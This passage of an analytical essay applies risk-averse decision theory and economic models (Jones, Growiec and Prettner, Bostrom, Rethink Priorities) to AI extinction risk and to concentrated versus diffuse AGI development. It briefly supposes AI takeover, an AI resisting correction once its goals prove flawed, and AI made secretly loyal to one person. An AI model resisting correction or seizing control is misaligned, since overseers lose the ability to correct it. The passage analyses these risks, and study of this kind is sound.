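In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) ask whether such doubts undermine the case for AI safety work. They accept that there is little objective guidance about the probabilities. They describe assumptions under which the work would do less good than malaria nets: only 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a $1 billion programme that removes 0.001% of that risk. The programme would then save one life per $100,000. They find this combination of assumptions unreasonable and, with less confidence, doubt that it belongs in any reasonable set of probabilities. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, they conclude that ambiguity aversion does not defeat their argument.

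They also say it would be too pessimistic to think that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. This may be true, but it isn't enough to reassure a very ambiguity-averse person. If even one reasonable set of probabilities implies that the work raises the risk on balance, the work's lowest expected value is negative, and a low α gives that value most of the weight.

### What counts as doing nothing

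Difference-making risk aversion has a further problem in AI policy, because a government has to decide what "doing nothing" means. Suppose a minister with k = 2 is choosing whether to allow an AI system that has an 8% chance of causing a loss of 90 units and otherwise brings a gain of 10.

- If doing nothing means that the system stays unbuilt, allowing it has a value of −90 + 0.92² × 100 = −5.4. The minister should not allow it.
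- If doing nothing means that companies go ahead, stopping them has a 92% chance of losing 10 units and an 8% chance of saving 90. This is worth −10 + 0.08² × 100 = −9.4, so the minister should not stop them.

With these values, the minister should leave things as they are for any risk between 5.1% and 31.6%, a range that includes many expert estimates. Within that range, the answer depends on which policy counts as the default rather than on the dangers or benefits of AI. A minister who applies REU to the state of the world avoids this problem and should stop the system at any risk above 5.1%. For the sake of argument, Greaves and colleagues accept the idea of doing nothing, but they note that preferences of this kind fail without it.

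### Rethink Priorities' estimates

Laura Duffy's 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, compared the effects of these attitudes on real charitable choices. The options included malaria nets, road safety laws, campaigns to free hens from cages, and two ways of improving the lives or deaths of farmed shrimp. She also included two hypothetical kinds of project to reduce existential risk. The riskier kind would do more good on average, but was less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Duffy assumed that the benefits of each would last either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

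She used four main models:

- REU, which she applied to eight states of the world that differ in whether hens suffer greatly, whether shrimp do, and whether humanity loses its future.
- Difference-making REU (DMREU), which applies the same formula to the change that a donation makes.
- Weighted-linear utility, also applied to that change.
- Expected difference made (EDM), which counts any change in the probability of a catastrophe as a benefit or harm, even if no catastrophe would have happened, and then applies ambiguity aversion to the uncertain size of that change.

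The table gives some of the results as powers of ten. A score of 3 means $1,000 does at least 1,000 units of good, where a unit is roughly a year of healthy human life, adjusted for risk. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The DMREU and REU columns use moderate risk aversion, and the columns with ambiguity aversion use the higher of two levels.

| Project | Risk-neutral | DMREU | EDM, ambiguity-averse | REU | REU, ambiguity-averse |
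|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential project, long-lasting | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Safer existential project, long-lasting | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Riskier existential project, shorter | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Safer existential project, shorter | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An aversion to making no difference doesn't have to be strong to make all four existential projects worse than doing nothing. Duffy finds that DMREU rules out all four for anyone who would need at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before preferring it to saving 10 for certain, which corresponds to an exponent of only about 1.3. Ambiguity aversion rules out only the riskier projects, because the safer ones have a good chance of reducing the risk and little chance of raising it.

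A longer future doesn't make a project with negative value worthwhile, because it multiplies the harm if the project backfires as well as the benefit if it succeeds. The riskier project's DMREU score falls from −3 to −5 when its effects last longer.

Duffy's follow-up for Rethink Priorities counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years, to see whether work on existential risk is worthwhile without assumptions about the distant future. She modelled twelve versions of a $100 million project, varying the chance that it had an effect, the chance that the effect was good, and the size of the effect. Malaria nets gained about 19 years of healthy life per $1,000. The existential risk projects she considered at least possible gained between 13 and 844 on average, so some of them did better than nets even without counting later generations.

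Two of these projects show how much reliability matters. Both had a 90% chance of affecting the risk, and their average gains were almost the same, at 188 and 200 years per $1,000. But the chance that any effect would be good was 90% for the first and 55% for the second. At a low level of difference-making risk aversion, the first was worth about 2 units and the second about −63. At the higher level of ambiguity aversion, they were worth about 126 and 40 units, both more than malaria nets.

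The models sometimes give conflicting results. For one large and reliable project, at what Duffy calls low risk aversion in each model, the value was about −16 under DMREU and about 100 under weighted-linear utility. In her follow-up, Duffy states that aversion to bad states raises the value of existential work relative to other causes, but in her scores it lowers that value relative to malaria nets. The same large project was 44 times as cost-effective as nets for a risk-neutral donor, but only about 6 times as cost-effective under REU. Her results therefore do not confirm the simple insurance argument, although REU was still much more favorable to existential projects than DMREU was.

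Duffy describes many of her inputs as guesses, including the chance that a project backfires, which largely determines the results. She also suggests extending the first model to cover risks of future suffering. If the model included lasting tyranny, a project could prevent extinction and still make the future worse. A donor averse to doing harm would need to count that outcome as backfiring.

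## Risk aversion in economic models of AI

Economists who study AI risk usually keep expected utility theory and, like Bernoulli, represent risk aversion by the curvature of the utility function. In their models, society should be cautious about taking risks with AI because people who are already well off gain little from becoming much richer. The acceptable risk of extinction depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines and how much people value staying alive.

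### Constant relative risk aversion

Most of these models use constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility. If c is a person's annual consumption, then

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

or ū + ln c when γ = 1. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all, and the coefficient γ sets the curvature. As *Why wait?* (2026), a paper on decisions over time, explains, the coefficient is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when resources grow by 1%. Someone with γ = 0 would value an even chance of consuming $50,000 or $100,000 a year at its average of $75,000. With γ = 1 they would value it at about $70,700, and with γ = 2 at about $66,700.

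If γ is 1 or less, utility grows without limit as consumption rises. If γ is above 1, the second term of the formula is negative and shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it.

To use the formula for decisions about extinction, economists need to know how much consumption people would give up to stay alive. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. If death has a utility of 0 and today's average consumption counts as 1, life at that level has a utility of 6 whatever γ is. Higher consumption then has these utilities:

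| Consumption (today = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 55 | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Infinite | infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

Suppose AI could make everyone infinitely wealthy at once, and the alternative was today's consumption forever. A planner with a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of 1 would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty. With γ = 2, the planner would accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction, and with γ = 3, at most 1 in 13.

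### Jones's trade of growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI system that raises growth but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption by g = 10% and brings a δ = 1% chance of extinction, a risk figure Jones made up for illustration. Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and survivors then consume the same amount forever. If the society runs the AI for T years, its chance of survival is e^(−δT) and its consumption is e^(gT) times today's.

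Running the AI for one more year brings a probability δ of losing u(c), the whole value of life. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is marginal utility. The society should stop when the cost equals the benefit, which happens when

u(c) ÷ [c × u′(c)] = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is 6 today and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. With g/δ = 10, the society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

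| γ | Consumption when AI stops (today = 1) | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ = 1, the value of a year of life rises with the logarithm of consumption, so reaching 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. With γ = 2, it rises linearly with consumption, and a 57% increase is enough.

The result is just as sensitive to the annual risk. If that risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5, below today's value of 6, and the society should never turn the AI on, even with γ = 1. In that case, doubling the annual risk cuts the total risk the society should accept from a third to zero.

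Jones notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, since they gain more from growth. With γ = 2, a person on half the average American consumption would start using the AI at any annual risk below 4%, while a person on twice the average would do so only below about 0.8%. But at this γ, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, so the formula wrongly implies that the billions of people who live on less would be better off dead.

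The model also assumes that growth stops when the AI is turned off. In an Effective Altruism Forum post on the paper, Houlden (2024) adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and finds that it weakens the case for accepting risk, because survivors would get richer even without the AI. If we add this growth to Jones's model and discount the future at 2% a year, the planner with γ = 1 stops using the AI after 30 years instead of 40, at a total risk of 26%.

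### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, society decides once and for all whether to adopt AI. Adoption raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, but it might kill everyone at the start. Jones also considers a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite immediately, and a version in which AI halves the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction in each case.

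| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Singularity | Singularity, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, infinite consumption raises the limit on acceptable extinction risk by only about two percentage points, while longer lives raise it by 24. The curvature of the utility function reduces the value of extra consumption within a year, but not the value of extra years. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year in addition to the death rate, so halving the death rate raises a person's discounted years of life from 50 to about 67. This increase would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if AI brought no extra growth.

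Giving the future more weight lowers the highest acceptable extinction risk if AI leaves lifespans unchanged, but raises it if AI lengthens them. For a singularity with γ = 3, Jones's lower discount rate reduces this limit from 2.6% to 0.9% in the first case and raises it from 26.9% to 91% in the second. The second result depends on adding up welfare across a growing number of people. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and a planner who does not discount the future would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve this.

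### The Economics of p(doom)

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider a wider range of futures in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their scenarios depend on four questions:

- Does AI arrive that can do every economically valuable task better than people?
- Does it take over the most important decisions?
- Do its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start?
- If its goals are good at first, will it resist correction when they later turn out to be flawed?

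A takeover leads to doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, if the answer to either of the last two questions is yes. If each of the four answers is equally likely to be yes or no, the probability of doom is 0.5³ + 0.5⁴, or about 19%. Without a takeover, slow human decisions limit economic growth to 1.75% a year. After a takeover, growth might be from 5% to 40%.

Growiec and Prettner use CRRA utility with coefficients of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2, and consider 1.5 realistic. The table shows what their planner would accept if growth is 30% a year after a takeover and the discount rate is 3%. In the last column, extinction is certain and only its timing is in question.

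| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

(One passage of the paper gives 0.0028% for γ = 1.5, but its table and its summary of results both support 0.28%.) If the danger instead keeps growing with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with γ = 1.5 never builds the AI.

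For γ above 1, these limits are much lower than Jones's, mainly because Growiec and Prettner's assumptions imply a higher value of life. They set utility at zero for a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption for γ = 1, 430 years for γ = 1.5, and 47,000 years for γ = 2. If we use Jones's value of six years and keep Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises to about 16% for γ = 1.5 and 8% for γ = 2. The 0.28% figure therefore comes more from an implausibly high value of life than from realistic risk aversion.

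The paper also estimates how much consumption society should give up for safety. With γ = 1, its planner would give up 87.5% every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Because consumption grows by 30% a year in this future, that sacrifice sets people back by only about seven years.

Growiec and Prettner warn that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to take the gamble. They think these people's public appearances and careers suggest exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Coefficients of 1 or less partly represent this possibility. In the table, the planner with γ = 1 accepts about 160 times as much risk as the one with γ = 1.5.

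*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) examines how a constant yearly risk of extinction acts like a discount rate, making the future worth less and so less worth protecting. Suppose a planner already discounts by 1% a year for other reasons. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, cutting it by a tenth of a percentage point adds about 2.6 discounted years to humanity's future. If the risk is 5%, the same cut adds less than 0.3 years. Expected utility theory can therefore make a small cut in risk seem less worthwhile when the risk is large, as a convex risk function does when catastrophe is likely.

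### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. Jones starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Americans also gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

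In the baseline model, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending could remove up to half of this risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP each year, even if the model gives no weight to future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the danger, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

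Jones sets γ, the curvature of utility, at 2 throughout. Raising γ in the baseline model, while keeping the value of life at $10 million, unexpectedly lowers the best level of safety spending, from about 18% of GDP at γ = 1 to 14% at γ = 3. Safety spending reduces consumption now, and with a higher γ each further cut in consumption hurts more. A convex risk function has the opposite effect. With γ = 2 and the risk function r(p) = p², the best level rises from 15.8% to about 23%, almost exactly what Jones finds for a planner without such a function who faces twice the risk.

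### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applies curvature to length of life instead of consumption, and counts only people who are already alive. In the simplest version, they can expect another 40 years without superintelligence, or 1,400 years if it arrives safely and stops ageing. An immediate launch increases their life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%.

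Bostrom accepts that people may value later years less, and points out that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He represents this attitude with CRRA utility over years of life, adjusted for quality and discounted over time, using coefficients of 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35 from research in health economics. All three are below 1, so utility has no upper limit. Without discounting or any change in quality of life, a coefficient of 0.26 lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. With Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3% and the assumption that life after superintelligence is twice as good, the highest acceptable risk for launching now instead of never falls from 72% to 61%.

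Most of Bostrom's models also let society wait while safety improves. In these models, curvature in the utility function makes the best delay longer and an immediate launch less attractive, but the risk at launch is usually only somewhat lower than for a risk-neutral planner. He concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the results.

These coefficients are a doubtful measure of how people feel about dying soon. Someone with γ = 0.26 and 40 years left would refuse a coin flip between death and 80 years, but would accept one between death and 103 years. Many people would surely refuse that too. A utility function with an upper limit might fit their preferences better. Bostrom tests one and gets broadly similar launch dates, though it can imply much more caution when the potential gain is very large.

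### Smaller gains or a heavier catastrophe

Curvature in the utility function reduces the value of AI's benefits but still weights extinction by its probability. A convex risk function instead gives extinction more weight than its probability, without changing the value of the benefits.

A planner can have both attitudes. In Jones's first model, extinction is the worst outcome and the chance of avoiding it is e^(−δT). If r(p) = pᵏ, that chance has a weight of e^(−kδT), so the planner acts as if the yearly risk were k times as high, and stops when a year of life is worth g/(kδ) years of consumption. With g = 10% and δ = 1%, the planner accepts these total risks:

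| | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 33% | 6.5% | 0% |
| γ = 2 | 4% | 0.9% | 0% |

For k = 1.5, the planner with γ = 1 stops after less than seven years instead of 40, and the planner with γ = 2 stops after about 11 months. For k = 2, g/(kδ) is only 5, so neither planner ever turns the AI on.

The two kinds of caution differ most when AI could lengthen lives. In Jones's second model, with 10% growth and a halved death rate, raising γ from 2 to 3 lowers the acceptable risk only from 29.0% to 26.5%. Keeping γ at 2 and raising k from 1 to 2 lowers it to 15.8%. Curvature in consumption does little to restrain a planner who hopes to abolish ageing, but a planner with a convex risk function requires better odds whatever the benefit is.

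As with Kent's particle collider, a convex risk function makes a 10% chance that everyone dies worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. The two are equivalent in Jones's models, although Jones acknowledges that many people think otherwise.

*The Economics of p(doom)* suggests representing any extra weight on extinction by a higher discount rate. That may work for a danger that continues year after year, but it fails for an immediate one. With γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% increases the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 0.22% to 0.28%, although extra weight on extinction should reduce it.

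### Objections that curvature avoids

A planner whose caution comes only from the curvature of the utility function still maximises expected utility, and so avoids the main objections to REU. The planner obeys the sure-thing principle and Betweenness, never accepts a loss to remove a later option, and has no reason to refuse free information.

The earlier example of the government and the free test shows the difference. Refusing to license the system had a utility of 1, and licensing it gave an 89% chance of 1, a 10% chance of 2 and a 1% chance of 0. If curvature reduces the utility of the great benefits from 2 to 1.05, licensing is worth 0.995 and the government refuses. If a test then shows that the system is powerful, licensing is worth (10 × 1.05) ÷ 11, or about 0.95, and the government still refuses. It can therefore run the test without fearing that the result will lead it to take a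 gamble it now rejects.

Curvature does not solve the problems that led Buchak and others to look for an alternative. It cannot explain the usual Allais choices when people care only about the money, and Rabin's argument about small bets still applies. In CRRA models, γ also determines how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another, so someone's savings may reveal little about their attitude to extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest using Epstein-Zin-Weil preferences, a more general kind of utility, to separate risk aversion from this willingness to shift consumption.

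The curvature of each person's utility from consumption also has no effect on gambles over the number of lives saved. However high γ is, a planner who adds up everyone's utility must prefer a 50% chance of saving 2.1 billion people and a 50% chance of saving none to saving one billion for certain.

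## Concentrated or diffuse AI: which outcome is ranked worst

Jones's economic models contain only one catastrophe, so a more cautious planner always accepts less risk from AI. Choosing between concentrated and diffuse development may mean accepting a higher risk of one catastrophe to lower the risk of another. Many people in the debate think concentration would make extinction less likely, because rival developers would no longer race each other, but would make lasting tyranny more likely, because nobody could resist whoever was in charge.

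### Two probabilities decide the comparison

Suppose that extinction, lasting tyranny and flourishing are the only possible outcomes. Let W, M and B be the utilities of the worst, middle and best of them, in whatever order a person ranks them. If an option has a probability w of the worst outcome and b of the best, its risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is

W + r(1 − w) × (M − W) + r(b) × (B − M).

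Only two probabilities matter here, the chance of avoiding the worst outcome and the chance of reaching the best. If one option makes both at least as high and one of them higher, it stochastically dominates the other option, and everyone who shares the ranking should choose it, however risk-averse they are. Risk attitude can change the choice only when one option is better at avoiding the worst outcome and the other is better at reaching the best.

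In that case, let w₁ and b₁ belong to the option with the lower chance of the worst outcome, and w₂ and b₂ to its rival. The option with the lower chance of the worst outcome is better if

[r(1 − w₁) − r(1 − w₂)] × (M − W) > [r(b₂) − r(b₁)] × (B − M).

The left side is what it gains at the bottom of the ranking, and the right side is what it gives up at the top. Every option is at least as likely to avoid the worst outcome as to reach the best, so the probabilities on the left are at least as high as those on the right. A convex risk function is steeper at high probabilities, so it enlarges the left side relative to the right, and a higher k strengthens this effect. Greater risk aversion can therefore only help the option that makes the bottom-ranked outcome less likely.

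If concentration makes extinction less likely and tyranny more likely, there are three possibilities:

| Effect of concentration | Extinction ranks lowest | Tyranny ranks lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Removes more extinction risk than it adds tyranny risk | Concentrate, whatever k is | Depends on the utilities and k |
| Removes as much as it adds | Concentrate, whatever k is | Diffuse, whatever k is |
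| Adds more tyranny risk than it removes extinction risk | Depends on the utilities and k | Diffuse, whatever k is |

In the middle row, flourishing is equally likely under both policies. Two ministers with opposite rankings will choose opposite policies, and becoming more or less cautious would not change either minister's choice. In the other rows, one minister has a dominant option, so only the other's choice can depend on a risk function.

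### When tyranny ranks below extinction

The following probabilities are invented:

| Policy | Tyranny | Extinction | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Diffusion | 2% | 20% | 78% |

Set extinction at 0 and flourishing at 100, and let tyranny have a utility of t, which is below zero. Diffusion is better if

−t × (0.98ᵏ − 0.90ᵏ) > 100 × (0.80ᵏ − 0.78ᵏ).

For k = 1, diffusion is the better choice only if tyranny is worse than −25. The break-even point rises to −21.0 for k = 2 and −17.6 for k = 3, so a more cautious person chooses diffusion at milder levels of tyranny. If two ministers put tyranny at −22, the one with k = 1 should concentrate development and the one with k = 2 should choose diffusion. If they put it at −100, both should choose diffusion.

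Someone who ranks tyranny as the worst outcome may still have reason to choose concentration over diffusion. If they assign tyranny a utility of −10, they should choose concentration unless their risk-aversion exponent is above about 6, because diffusion doubles the risk of extinction.

The break-even point depends more on the probabilities than on the exponent k. If diffusion brought a 25% chance of extinction and a 73% chance of flourishing, the break-even point for k = 1 would fall from −25 to −87.5. Raising k from 1 to 3 in the original example moves it by less than eight points.

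A person may also be unsure what kind of tyranny to expect. Suppose it is equally likely to be comfortable, with a utility of 50, or miserable, with a utility of −90. REU requires a minister to treat these as separate outcomes, since only one ranks below extinction. For a minister with k = 2, diffusion is then better by 0.48 units. If the minister used the average utility of −20 instead, concentration would be better by 0.15 units.

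### When extinction ranks lowest

Now suppose that tyranny is better than extinction, with a utility between 0 and 100. These probabilities are also invented:

| Policy | Extinction | Tyranny | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Diffusion | 15% | 5% | 80% |

Concentration is better if

t × (0.95ᵏ − 0.85ᵏ) > (100 − t) × (0.80ᵏ − 0.70ᵏ).

Concentration is the better choice if tyranny is worth more than 50 for k = 1, 45.5 for k = 2 and 41.0 for k = 3, so greater risk aversion now favours concentration. If tyranny is worth 48, a risk-neutral minister (k = 1) should choose diffusion, while a minister with k = 2 should choose concentration, accepting five times the risk of tyranny to cut the risk of extinction by two thirds.

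In both examples, tripling the exponent moves the break-even point by less than a tenth of the distance between extinction and flourishing, so it changes the decision only for people whose value for tyranny falls within that range. Reversing the ranking of tyranny and extinction has a larger effect. With the probabilities in this example, anyone who ranks tyranny below extinction should choose diffusion at every exponent, because diffusion makes tyranny less likely and flourishing more likely. With the probabilities in the previous example, anyone who ranks extinction lowest should choose concentration at every exponent.

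### The Cold War version

Western philosophers had a similar argument about nuclear weapons, in which the two catastrophes were nuclear war and Soviet domination. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, observed that people's views on deterrence tend to follow the "ordering of their fears". Opponents of the weapons mostly feared nuclear war more than Soviet domination, and supporters mostly the reverse.

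McMahan considered war much worse than Soviet domination. He argued that the United States should replace its nuclear deterrent with a non-nuclear defence, even if this made domination more likely, as long as the added risk of domination was not much larger than the reduction in the risk of war. This mostly follows from his ranking, although it sounds like a principle of caution. If disarming adds no more risk of domination than it removes risk of war, peace is at least as likely as before and war is less likely, so disarmament is the dominant option for anyone who ranks war lowest.

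Values and risk attitude matter only if the probability of domination rises by more than the probability of war falls. If domination is worth half as much as peace, and war is worth nothing, an expected utility maximiser will accept a rise of up to two percentage points in the probability of domination for each point cut from the probability of war. A risk-avoidant person will accept a somewhat larger rise.

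### Whether lasting tyranny is worse than extinction

The ranking depends on value judgments that no formula can supply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that putting a figure on the loss of humanity's future requires explicit choices about values.

The most direct reason to rank tyranny lower is the suffering it would cause. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* cites the Khmer Rouge, which murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, and argues that being trapped under such a regime with little hope of recovery could be as bad as extinction or worse. Pettigrew's billion years of misery is an extreme case of such suffering.

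Who takes power also matters. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson notes that a person who seizes control of the world is likely to be unusually selfish or ruthless, and might be sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely for an AI system. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, but has doubts because an AI that seized power would be one whose training had failed in an important way, and a human ruler who already had everything would have less to gain from mistreating people. People might also survive an AI takeover, so it is not the same as extinction. If they did not, a civilisation of AI systems might still have some value, which anyone who assigns extinction a value of zero leaves out.

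McMahan argues for the opposite ranking, starting from the fact that most people under Soviet rule found their lives worth living. He adds that people who would rather die than live under domination can still choose to, while a war kills people who would rather live. His most important point is that future generations would exist under domination and might not exist after a war. His point about choosing to die is weaker for a tyranny with advanced AI, which might watch people closely enough to prevent suicide. The claim that life would be worth living may be true of some tyrannies and false of others.

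Permanence is harder to assess because no past tyranny has been permanent. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Soviet Union, which McMahan's readers feared in 1986, collapsed in 1991. According to 80,000 Hours, such regimes have fallen to outside competition, internal resistance or problems of succession. AI might remove all three threats, including succession, since a dictator could leave an AI system in charge of the army and police with instructions to pursue the same goals forever.

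How much this matters depends on whether the chance of collapse falls to zero or only becomes very small. If AI reduced it to one in a million per year, the tyranny would last a million years on average, a thousandth of the billion years the Earth may remain habitable. Someone who adds up value over that whole period could treat the tyranny as a long delay and rank it far above extinction, provided that people recovered and then did well. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their grandchildren would see little difference between a million years and forever.

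If a tyranny might end, the ranking also depends on a person's attitude to risk. Suppose someone must choose between certain extinction, worth 0, and a tyranny that will either last forever, worth −50, or give way to a future worth 100. An expected utility maximiser should prefer the tyranny if the chance of recovery is above 33%. Someone with k = 2 needs a chance of at least 58%, and someone with k = 3 needs 69%. Two people can therefore agree about the value of every final outcome and still disagree about whether a new tyranny would be worse than extinction.

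### How likely lasting tyranny is

80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%, but stresses that its inputs are very uncertain. The economist Bryan Caplan has estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, gives a much higher figure of about 23% for the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. It also covers more than tyranny, because a small ruling group might govern well or hand power back. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and only about eight percentage points come from routes that involve a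 company leader alone, since a government can usually stop a company that becomes too powerful.

The lower estimates would change the first example considerably. Suppose concentration brings a 1% chance of tyranny instead of 10%, and diffusion brings 0.2% instead of 2%, while the extinction risks stay at 10% and 20%. Diffusion is then better only if tyranny is worse than about −1,150 for k = 1, or −830 for k = 3. A person who accepts these figures has a reason to oppose concentration only if they think tyranny is many times worse than extinction, as Pettigrew's miserable future would be.

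### A single Western project

In a 2024 Forethought paper on whether to merge Western AI projects, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several in three respects.

- **Racing:** Ending the rivalry between Western projects might help less than it seems, since rivals can also compete to look responsible, and regulation might slow them down without a merger. A larger American lead over China would give the United States more time to pause at a dangerous stage, but China might merge its own projects in response.
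- **Security:** One project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also be a more tempting target for theft.
- **Power:** Without Western competitors to expose it, someone could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to them. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would be weaker. It would be closely tied to the US government. Rules could limit these dangers, but a project that had become powerful enough might ignore them.

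Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger because they expect it to concentrate power greatly without much reducing the risk of an AI takeover. If extinction is equally likely either way and a merger turns some of the chance of flourishing into a chance of tyranny, keeping several projects dominates merging under both rankings. Someone who accepts their probabilities can therefore agree with their verdict without deciding whether tyranny is worse than extinction.

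They list several ways they could be wrong. The most relevant is that AI takeover, or the spread of technologies that could end the world, might be a greater danger than concentrated power once each is weighted by its probability. They doubt this, but say they have not modelled it and that they put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Expected utility theory weights each danger by its probability in the same way, so the verdict does not depend on giving extra weight to the worst case.

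They also think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, a single project could be limited to training and safety testing, while several projects could need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system.

### If the first project becomes a world government

Forethought's later *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a more extreme possibility, in which the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns into a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would by default decide what the AI is built to do. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project could soon have the means to disarm other countries and prevent them from building rival systems. The project might choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to.

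A private company is the least likely kind of project to reach this position, because its own government could take it over first. The paper still argues that the possibility of world government favours a government-led project, because a company's rules are not designed for holding political power and a government that stepped in late would do so hastily. The possibility also favours control by several democratic countries, since the others could object if one became authoritarian. Finally, it favours a temporary arrangement that members must renegotiate later.

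The paper does not favour giving everyone on Earth a vote. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while moving from there to the whole world multiplies it by only about 80. The paper also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

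*AGI and World Government* limits these arguments to one scenario and does not recommend the arrangement overall. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, goes further and tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible plan. Members would ban the largest AI training runs outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding countries. Leaders of all the founding members could shut down the data centres, in case the United States tried to take them over.

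MacAskill hesitates about the arrangement mainly because it would be unusual, might lead to poor decisions through bureaucracy, and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. He disagrees with Hadshar and Davidson less than it seems, because much of their worry is about a project under a single government.

In the first example, suppose tyranny has a utility of −100 and such safeguards turn some of its 10% probability under concentration into flourishing. Concentration becomes better than diffusion once the chance of tyranny falls below 7.0% for k = 1, 6.6% for k = 2 or 6.2% for k = 3. People with quite different attitudes to risk would therefore demand nearly the same improvement.

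### What each side appeals to

People who favour central control usually argue that private companies cannot keep the technology safe. *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, asserts that "No startup can handle superintelligence" and forecasts a US government project by 2027 or 2028. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage supports a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which would pool the resources of many countries and companies. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says its purpose would be to serve safety, security and the global interest, but he is not sure that it is the right plan. These are claims about probabilities, so someone who thought that companies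 could protect their systems just as well would not have this reason to centralize, whatever they thought of extinction or risk.

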